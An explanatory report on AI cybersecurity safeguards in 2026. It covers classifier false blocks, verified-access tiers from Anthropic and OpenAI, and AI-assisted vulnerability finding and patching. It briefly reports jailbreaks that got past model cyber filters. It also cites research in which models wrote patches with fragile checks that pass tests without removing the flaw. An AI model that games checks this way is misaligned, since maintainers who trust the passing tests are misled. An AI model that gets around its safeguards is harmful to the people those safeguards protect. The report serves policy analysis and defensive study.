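Developers may still be acting on reports of wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic says that such reports help it narrow its safeguards, and it may retrain its classifiers without announcing each change, but outsiders can't verify this. A developer could let them check by keeping a fixed set of legitimate security requests and publishing the share that its safeguards block after every update.

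Anthropic also handles reports of jailbreaks differently from reports of wrong blocks. For jailbreaks of Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its help pages give no response time for reports of wrong blocks. Some difference is reasonable because a missed attack could do far more damage than a wrong block, but an incident responder who is wrongly blocked may need an answer just as quickly.

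### The case for cautious blocking

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so with a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches something probably harmless. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case, where the model did only routine defensive work.

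Strict cyber filters also allow companies to release powerful models such as Fable 5, whose users mostly want help with something other than hacking. Companies may have little choice, because the Trump administration made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of release, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Because a small number of attacks cause much of the total harm, as Linder and colleagues point out, stopping even one of those could justify many wrong blocks.

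The main argument against strict blocking is that attackers can use other models. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* refused zero to ten of the 1,290 requests and completed 59–64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. An attacker can download such a model, while a defender whose employer approves only certain tools may have no alternative to a filtered one. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report, so the stricter classifier blocks something that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

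The reply is strong for work that open models already do well, but much weaker for the rare abilities that only the best closed models have. Filtering those abilities denies attackers something, at least until open models catch up. Anthropic's principle of blocking vulnerability finding that other models can't match follows the same reasoning, although Anthropic also blocks much more as a safety margin.

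An experiment by Saebo and colleagues suggests where developers could draw a narrower line for blocking requests. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek and MiMo, to write exploits with and without a finished proof of concept. With one, DeepSeek's successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 at level 3 and from 15 to 26 out of 27 at level 4. MiMo also improved at both levels. The researchers saw the jump begin at level 3, and neither model produced an exploit for the level 1 tasks even with a proof of concept.

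A level 1 proof of concept is also the kind of small test maintainers want in a bug report, so blocking it makes reports harder to verify for little apparent gain in safety. However, the experiment covered only 76 tasks and two models, and a stronger model might turn a simple crash into an exploit. A developer would have to repeat the experiment with its own best model before changing which requests it blocks.

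## Verifying defenders and giving them wider access

Some defenders will need help with requests that a developer blocks, however carefully it chooses what to block, because penetration testers use working exploits just as criminals do. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep strict safeguards for the general public and loosen them for people and organisations they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Many practitioners now need verification to use the best models for their job.

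### What an identity check adds

A loose filter does less harm when fewer of the users it screens are attackers. In the earlier invented example, loosening the filter let through about 18,000 more legitimate requests and 250 more malicious ones, or one malicious request for every 72 legitimate ones. If the developer loosens it only for verified users, and verification keeps out 90% of the malicious requests and 20% of the legitimate ones, this lets through about 14,400 more legitimate requests and 25 more malicious ones, or one malicious request for every 576 legitimate ones.

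The improvement depends heavily on the 90%, which is hard to measure because a successful impostor looks like any other approved user. Confirming someone's identity doesn't show what they will do with the model, and it doesn't stop a thief who takes over an approved account. Both companies therefore set login rules for approved users and keep some safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each level of access unlocked in May. A user asks for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a defensive alternative, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. If the verified user then asks it to run the exploit against a live address, GPT-5.5 declines,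 but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specially approved testers, carries out the attack on a test service.

### How the programmes grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join, because it was still adjusting its filters for everyone else.

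Anthropic started Project Glasswing two months later, on 7 April. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the first participants, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Glasswing gave its members Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. A separate Anthropic scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals.

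A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the approach of Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

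According to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 April that it would restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for doing the same with Mythos. This was only a partial reversal, because OpenAI had already said that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter controls, and had first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its previous such model, to a limited group of vetted users.

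In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 6 October, it merged Glasswing and the CVP into a single three-tier programme under the CVP's name, and planned to move Glasswing's existing members into the most permissive tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

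OpenAI introduced its current access tiers in August as part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* describes Daybreak Blue as a way to use the flagship models with some of the "annoying" controls switched off, and Daybreak Red as permission to use them for offensive work. In September OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level on its scale of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

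### The terms in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their terms since October. Anthropic has added Mythos 5.2, cut its target time for reviewing lowest-tier applications from seven business days to two, and started accepting applications for some customer-facing products. The table shows the latest terms from both companies.

| | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team Access | Anthropic Specialized Access | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | OpenAI Daybreak Red |
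|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to | Individuals and organisations | Organisations, up to 75 users | Organisations, up to 25 users | Adults and organisations | Organisations |
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Attack tests on critical infrastructure; the most severe techniques | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
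| Models with fewer blocks | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | The same | The same | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Also GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Identity check or business review | Separate approval with stronger checks |
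| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced weekly. Stricter from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, company devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection | Hardware security key for individuals | Single sign-on; GPT-6 Cyber's API also restricts network addresses by default |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | The same | The same | Zero retention needs separate approval | The same; GPT-6 Cyber adds safety processing |
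| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; joint review with the US government | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier but varies which tasks they will do. OpenAI also varies the models by tier, so its lower tier falls behind as new models come out. An individual with Blue access gets fewer refusals than the general public on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. By late November, OpenAI had extended reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to some Blue users, but only those whose organisation also had Red approval.

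Anthropic compared its access tiers on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt for users outside the programme. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

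If most of the tasks were offensive, the 46 blocks could be what Anthropic intended for Defense Access. The test doesn't measure how often that tier blocks work it should allow. Once a user had Red Team access, the safeguards gave no protection on these tasks, so protection depended on approving the right people and catching abuse afterwards.

The new tiers also reduced some users' access. On 2 September Anthropic emailed a company an approval, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that unblocked "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases". The old CVP had only one level, and individuals could join it. On the newer models, penetration testing and red teaming require Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Existing members keep their old terms on the older models.

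### A volunteer maintainer

Anthropic would consider giving Defense Access to a volunteer who maintains a small compression library alone and wants a model's help reproducing the crashes that strangers report. The maintainer needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Approval can come quickly. Van de Meer, the blogger whose session switched models in September, went through the old programme's application the same day.

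Defense Access covers triage and validation, which is most of what this maintainer needs, but not exploit development. That matters when a severity rating depends on whether an attacker could turn a crash into control of the machine, as it did for curl's serious HTTP/2 flaw. To move up a tier, the maintainer would have to apply as an organisation.

OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, at least two secure sign-in methods and a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard before it checks their identity. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count as the physical key. The setup switches off password login and ordinary email recovery, so a maintainer who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Existing users had until 1 October to comply.

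These rules make stolen accounts much less likely, but they add cost and risk for unpaid maintainers. They are also awkward for pseudonymous maintainers, who would have to reveal their legal names to the company. If the check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. A maintainer who passes gets Blue and can't apply for Red.

In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI also invites maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but it doesn't guarantee money or eligibility. Maintainers who want findings but don't need to run the model themselves can try Anthropic's OSS Scanner instead, if their project is important enough to qualify.

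### A small penetration-testing firm

For example, a two-year-old firm of five testers that tests small companies' websites will be considered for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has one recognised proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit. Without one, it has to show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted test report. It also has to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

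The CVE option may give small firms a new reason to send reports to open-source maintainers who already get too many. Finding one minor flaw in a project could be easier than collecting all the other documents.

Anthropic aims to finish the review in two weeks, though it warns that high demand is making reviews take longer. While the firm waits, it gets Defense Access if it qualifies. Red Team Access would then let the firm test its own systems, but would not cover client work. To use the model for clients, the firm must register a "managed service", in which its staff run the model and the client receives only results that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. If the firm applies for one after the other and Anthropic meets both targets, the firm would wait about three weeks before using the model on a client's website. Each service needs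 its own approval, and Anthropic can remove a firm that starts one before it is approved.

Requiring a second approval for client work has some justification. A bank that tests its own systems owns them, authorises the test and suffers if something goes wrong, whereas a testing firm could use the same model to test hundreds of other companies. But Anthropic could ask for details of client work in the first application, because a penetration-testing firm obviously intends to do some.

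OpenAI would refuse to let this firm use Daybreak for client work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* rules out "externally offered security services", although OpenAI's terms seem to cover the firm's work because they allow members to test systems they don't own with explicit permission. OpenAI sends such firms to a partner programme it launched in June, which Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes as a way for security vendors to use verified access in what they sell to customers.

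A freelance tester has a harder time getting access than the firm because neither company lets individuals apply for a tier that covers penetration testing. OpenAI says that some individuals have Red access as an exception.

### A bank's red team

An in-house red team at a large bank is the closest match to the applicant both programmes were designed for. To prove to Anthropic that it has a serious security programme, the bank can submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a current ISO 27001 certificate. It names the team and its leader, gives the team's approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also provides one piece of evidence of the testers' skill, such as a certificate or a redacted internal report. A bank that counts as a critical infrastructure operator also supplies its listing in its sector's registry.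 The bank doesn't need a second approval because it is testing its own systems.

The delays are more likely to come from the bank's existing IT arrangements. Anthropic requires data retention, but companies with confidential records often have agreements that stop an AI provider from keeping their data. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it can currently join only with a retention exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review automated safety flags.

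In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the 75-user limit, and exceeding it cuts off every workspace. If a bank had 70 testers and six administrators, the whole team would lose access until the bank removed someone.

Suppose the team also wants to attack a copy of the system that moves money between banks. Anthropic gives that work as an example for Specialized Access, but a bank doesn't qualify just because it runs critical infrastructure. It has to show that it's authorized to test such systems and list what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then reviews the application with the US government, with no target date. A bank outside the US therefore needs a foreign government's cooperation to use the most permissive tier on its own infrastructure.

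To get access to Daybreak Red, one of the bank's administrators contacts the bank's OpenAI account representative. OpenAI may ask an outside service, Persona, to verify the business, and then reviews whether the bank is suitable. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to the one for Red, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. After approval, an administrator still has to switch on access for the right people or project, and users of OpenAI's Codex app also have to switch it on themselves.

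### Blocks that continue after approval

Approved users of both programmes still run into blocks. Anthropic says this may happen even for work within the user's tier while it works to reduce false positives. OpenAI warns that some safeguards still apply under Daybreak Red, so the model may refuse a request or a separate system may block it.

These blocks are easy to confuse with a setup mistake. On some OpenAI models, a request that leaves out the access setting gets standard safeguards, even if it comes from an approved team. An incident responder who gets a refusal may have to work out whether the classifier, the project, the login or the toggle caused it.

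OpenAI recommends testing access by sending a harmless request, such as one to summarise a security checklist, and checking that it reached the approved model. That works for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which other users can't reach at all. On an ordinary model, though, the request would succeed whether or not reduced refusals were on. A team would learn more by trying a sample of its real defensive work, ideally before an emergency.

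### Retention and excluded customers

French trade publication LeMagIT describes the CVP in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) as an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get models without the usual filters. Anthropic says it needs to retain data to detect misuse. Retention is a sensible requirement for Red Team Access, given how little the safeguards blocked in its own test. But the retained conversations may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in the member's systems or a client's, which makes Anthropic a more attractive target.

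The problem has partial workarounds. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* said that members of the original programme could put security work in a separate workspace with data retention turned on. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI handles requests for zero retention separately, and projects that use it with GPT-6 Cyber generally need additional safety processing.

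Some defenders can't qualify however good their security is. Anthropic said in October that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI says only that Daybreak isn't available in every region.

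Compelled access is a real risk, because a government that can order a company to hand over customer data can probably order it to hand over a model account. But excluding applicants for this reason also shuts out honest hospitals and utilities in the same country, which can't change the law. Neither company lists excluded countries in its help pages, so an applicant may find out only by being turned down.

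OpenAI has publicised its work with military and government defenders. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, it says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September for defending civilian infrastructure. Anthropic is more cautious about military customers but evidently doesn't ban them, since NATO received access to Glasswing in June, according to a Financial Times report cited by SiliconANGLE.

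### The August withdrawals

SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that several security researchers lost their access to OpenAI's programme in August 2026, and that OpenAI decided to pause some training over the cyber abilities of an unreleased model. It is a second-hand summary and doesn't establish that one event caused the other.

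OpenAI has explained at least one set of withdrawals. On its troubleshooting page, it says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It writes that "this was our error" and apologises for the disruption. The apology is undated, but Daybreak Blue was not called that until 10 August, so the apology could concern the August withdrawals or a later mistake.

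OpenAI told the affected users to verify themselves again and reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Suspending them was reasonable if the faulty process had let in people who never proved their identity, but it also burdened researchers who may have done nothing wrong. Except where it had signs of misuse, OpenAI could have given users a short period to verify again before suspending them, which would have helped most those who were in the middle of an investigation.

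Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers need protection from arbitrary account suspensions. Verified access makes such suspensions more serious, because a suspended researcher now loses the wider access as well as the account.

### A few organisations or many

Anthropic began with a small group because a few companies maintain software that very many people use. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without using the model themselves. A small group also gives attackers fewer accounts to steal. If each member independently had a 1% chance of a leak, growing from 50 organisations to 200 would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 40% to 87%. Those running a programme with thousands of members have to assume that someone will misuse it, and rely on detecting misuse quickly.

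Anthropic also didn't think it had another safe option. In June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public the same month, with a filter that blocked many harmless requests. This suggests that the obstacle was partly the difficulty of blocking attackers without also blocking many defenders.

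OpenAI argues that access should be broad because defenders of every size face attacks. The first Glasswing members included some of the world's richest technology companies, which already employed many of the best security staff, while a water utility or a volunteer project was more likely to be short of help. Choosing members by hand also gives those members a commercial advantage over competitors who have to wait for access.

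Objective criteria are fairer than personal contacts, but they also exclude people. OpenAI's identity check is in principle open to "legitimate actors large and small", but a volunteer in an unsupported region can't pass it. Other organisations qualify but can't afford to take part. To help them, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

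The two approaches can be used in sequence. A short, narrow release lets the makers of widely used software fix the worst flaws first, and verified access can then widen as other models catch up. Anthropic roughly followed this order in moving from Glasswing to the CVP. However, Glasswing's partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme, which reduced the benefit to everyone outside it.

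### How much time restriction buys

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. OpenAI predicted in February that open-weight models with strong cyber abilities would arrive soon, and IDM quotes Anthropic as saying in June that cheap, fast ones were "around the corner". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the lag at 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

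If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have matched it between 7 October and 7 November 2026. The length of each defender's head start would then depend on when they joined.

| Joined | Head start with a six-month gap | Head start with a seven-month gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Glasswing launch, 7 April | 183 days | 214 days |
| June expansion, 2 June | 127 days | 158 days |
| Merged CVP, 6 October | 1 day | 32 days |

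Members who joined in October also got Mythos 5.1, a newer model with its own lead over downloadable models. If the gap stays steady, each new model gives its approved users another six or seven months of advantage, while restrictions on older models lose most of their value. When a developer releases a model, it could therefore set a date to reconsider the safeguards, and loosen them if downloadable models have caught up by then.

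The estimate is an average, so the gap for any one model could be shorter or longer, and an unusually strong model may keep its lead for longer. To run a large open-weight model, a criminal also needs suitable hardware or a hosting service that doesn't object. But attackers can also try to misuse a rival's closed model. By early May, tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). GPT-5.5 had by then been publicly available for about two weeks. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards after the UK institute's six-hour jailbreak, but a skilled attacker may not have had to wait until October.

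A well-staffed organisation such as Mozilla can fix a great deal in half a year, but many of the open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports needed longer. Most of the reports sent by 22 May still had no known patch on 2 November, when, by this estimate, downloadable models were reaching the level of the model that had found the flaws.

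## Using AI where defenders are short of capacity

A head start over attackers helps only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, and practitioners mostly want help with the fixing. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (October 2026) that experts saw remediation, not discovery, as the main bottleneck. Maintainers had already made the same point in May, when they asked Anthropic to slow down. Remediation covers several jobs, and AI has helped with some much more than others.

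| Task | What limits it | What AI has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Very little, with current models | Produced tens of thousands of candidates |
| Verifying them | Skilled people's time | Reproduces crashes well; judges real-world danger less well |
| Fixing them | Maintainers' time and knowledge of the code | Writes many usable patches, but often incomplete ones for hard bugs |
| Releasing the fix | Testing, and sometimes partners' approval | Helped some vendors ship far more fixes per release |
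| Installing it | Update systems, restarts, equipment that can't stop | Little |
| Detecting attacks | Analysts' time | Analysed a large attack log in hours; helped stop a fraudulent payment |

Defenders need the least extra help with finding vulnerabilities, although models haven't replaced older tools. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared Google's Big Sleep agent with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, on JavaScript engines. In six months Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap in the bugs they reported. That comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at about 60%. Even at 60%, each tool finds many bugs that the other misses, so a vendor that replaced its fuzzers with a model would leave some flaws for attackers to find.

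### What Glasswing's totals count

Project Glasswing is a large public test of whether finding flaws with AI makes software safer. Its results are easy to misread because Anthropic and outside trackers have published totals that count very different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---:|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | May 2026 | High- and critical-severity flaws that about 50 partners found in their own software |
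| 23,019 | May | Candidates from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects |
| 6,202 | May | The candidates that the model itself rated high or critical |
| Nearly 3,900 | May | Anthropic's projection of how many of those 6,202 really are high or critical |
| 530 | May | High- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers |
| 75 | May | How many of those 530 maintainers had patched |
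| 629 | November | Patched flaws of any severity on Anthropic's dashboard |
| 442 | November | CVEs that credit Anthropic, by VulnCheck's count |
| 217 | November | Findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger |

The partners' total is the largest with a severity rating, and outsiders know the least about it. In one of the few examples Anthropic gave, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The May announcement did not include how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

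Anthropic calculated its projection of nearly 3,900 by applying 62.4%, the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirmed as high or critical, to all 6,202 findings. Like the overall true positive rate, this share comes from findings that were probably not typical.

In November, VulnCheck published a much harsher summary, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compared the 217 fixed entries in the ledger with 37,966 "reported findings", which would mean that maintainers had fixed only 0.6%. Poireault (2026) repeated the low number in the trade press, writing in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that only 217 vulnerabilities had been fixed despite thousands of reports.

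The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in two ways. Anthropic had never reported most of the 37,966 candidates to anyone, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. Fixes are also slow to appear in the ledger. VulnCheck noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixed findings since September, but the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. The dashboard's figure of 12% of reports patched is fairer, though still low.

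In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's analysis against the dashboard and concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading. The article adds that the public record covers only the open-source work, so flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products with Mythos and quietly fixes appear in neither the ledger nor the dashboard.

Those hidden fixes could be the larger part of Glasswing's benefit. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150, Anthropic cited a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times as many patches as usual, and wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies employ the people responsible for the code and can ship a fix without persuading anyone outside. So Glasswing probably helped large vendors' software more than its public totals suggest, and volunteer projects less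 than the discovery totals suggest.

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or attackers may have had no use for them, so the count doesn't measure how many attacks Glasswing prevented.

### From a written patch to an accepted one

A model can write a patch in minutes, but the patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install it. The evidence is stronger for writing patches than for getting them accepted or installed.

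In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven automated systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. In the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and wrote patches for 11. The cost figure is unusually reliable because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and could test every patch. The competition provides little evidence about whether maintainers would accept such patches, since no team had to convince one. The systems are also more than a year old, so newer models may well do better at lower cost.

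When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that writes security patches, in October 2025, the team had got 72 fixes into open-source projects in six months, or about three a week. Human researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it. The rate is respectable for a new tool but much lower than the 21 reports a day that Anthropic was later sending.

Results are worse on harder bugs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used verified access to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to test both models on six serious and complicated CVEs. They either asked the model for a patch in one go, let it revise its patch after feedback from a validator, or let it explore freely. They also varied how the simulated developer wrote and how accurate and complete the information in the prompt was, because real bug reports are often wrong in places.

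A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program does. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, and sometimes subtly changed the program's behaviour. In other cases they added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

That last failure is the most worrying because it undermines an obvious way to check a patch. Anthropic recommends confirming that the original trigger no longer works, but a model can pass that test by blocking only that one input, and an attacker who varies it still gets through. A tired maintainer who sees the tests pass may then close the report, which is worse than leaving it open.

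Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password, a password manager company, concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to alter a program, add a vulnerability or hide one than to fix one. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from six CVEs chosen for their difficulty. Many of the bugs reported to curl are far simpler, and Stenberg found some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches almost exactly right. Both tested models also have successors. The finding does justify keeping an engineer who knows the code in charge of complicated fixes.

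How quickly vulnerabilities are patched seems to depend at least as much on who owns the code as on which model writes the patch. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, launched in a public test version in spring 2026. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about three a day of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the customers' bugs may have been easier to fix and Anthropic didn't say how many companies took part. Still, Anthropic gives a convincing reason for the difference, which is that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure.

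Large companies can also do some of this work for their customers. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, had also opened the project's clearinghouse to all customers. Unless such fixes also reach the original projects, the versions maintained by volunteers keep the flaws and only paying customers benefit.

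### Whether checking or fixing needs the help

Practitioners who call remediation the bottleneck may mean either checking reports or fixing flaws. A simple calculation shows when each matters more. Suppose a team spends *s* hours checking each report and *f* hours fixing each flaw that is dangerous enough to need an urgent fix. If a share *p* of the reports describe dangerous flaws, the team has to check 1/*p* reports to find one. The total time per dangerous flaw fixed is therefore

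*s*/*p* + *f*.

With invented values of one hour for checking and four for fixing, the result depends heavily on *p*.

| Share of reports that are dangerous | Hours per dangerous flaw fixed | If AI halves checking time | If AI halves fixing time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 14.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Faster checking saves more than twice as much time as faster fixing when most reports are minor, but faster fixing saves more when someone has already filtered the reports. curl's first batch from OSS Scanner belongs near the top row, while a project that receives a few reports from a careful outside firm belongs near the bottom.

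Practitioners are thus right that discovery isn't the main shortage, but a patch-writing tool is the wrong tool to start with for a maintainer with an inbox full of weak reports. A tool that reproduces each reported bug, removes duplicates and works out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code would help more. Models still judge reachability poorly, which makes it a good target for research. An unreliable tool could also do harm by discarding a serious report.

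In the 10% case, a team with 50 hours a week can fix about 3.6 dangerous flaws a week once it receives 36 or more reports. Sending it 500 doesn't increase the number of fixes unless the extra reports are better than the earlier ones. It may even reduce that number, because a team that feels obliged to read everything will spend its whole week on the first 50 reports and have no time left to fix anything. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* warned that patches could soon arrive late because maintainers were spending so long sorting AI-written reports.

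### Why more discoveries may not mean less risk

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was less positive about Glasswing than it had been in May. It wrote that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This is more persuasive than the same criticism from a rival or a security vendor, because Anthropic had the most to gain from a better verdict.

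Finding a vulnerability reduces risk only once users are running the fixed code. Until then, someone has to spend time checking the finding, and the stored description of the flaw could leak.

How much a fix helps also depends on how many similar flaws remain. Removing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another if the supply is almost endless, as Rescorla suspected, but if the supply is limited, a thorough search could leave attackers few flaws to find. Glasswing's totals can't distinguish these cases, because both could produce a long list of discoveries. A better test would be to scan the same program repeatedly with comparable effort and see whether the number of new serious flaws falls.

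Anthropic's long-term hope is to catch bugs before developers release their code. This is probably where AI can reduce risk with the least effort. A flaw that a programmer corrects the day after writing it needs no report, CVE number or embargo, and users don't have to install an update. Catching bugs before release doesn't help with code that is already widely used, which is the subject of most current reports.

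### Getting a fix onto users' machines

For large vendors, the slow part of an urgent fix often comes after the fix is written. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into triage, development, testing, review by partners such as mobile networks, delivery, and activation, which may require a restart. In an emergency, vendors can rush triage and development, and partner agreements usually allow exceptions, so most vendors' speed depends on testing and delivery.

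Vendors test patches because a bad one can do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix. Users can replace a broken phone app by downloading the next version, but if an update breaks the phone itself, they have to take it back to the shop or manufacturer. Vendors therefore often send an update to a few users first and watch for problems, which leaves everyone else exposed for longer. A failed update also makes people less willing to install the next one.

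Even a patch written quickly takes time to reach users. Many devices check for updates at fixed intervals. If each device checks once every 24 hours, at times spread evenly through the day, half of them will still lack the patch 12 hours after release. Users also put off restarting, and some avoid large downloads because they pay for data.

Anthropic wrote in May that vendors were rolling out patched software much more quickly. But most of its examples were about how many fixes vendors released, and a release with more fixes doesn't reach users any sooner.

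A commentator at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out in a note on a large batch of Microsoft fixes that customers still have the same number of Microsoft products to update. An update shouldn't take much longer to install just because it fixes more flaws. Users' work therefore depends on the number of releases, whereas maintainers have to spend time on each bug. Users would still have more work if vendors followed Anthropic's advice to shorten their patch cycles, because they would have to install updates more often.

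### Emergency measures that don't need a patch

A vendor that prepares in advance can protect users before a patch is ready. Silvanovich describes feature flags, which are switches in a program that the vendor controls from a remote server. Companies usually use them to test new features on some users, but in an emergency the vendor can use one to turn off the vulnerable part of the program.

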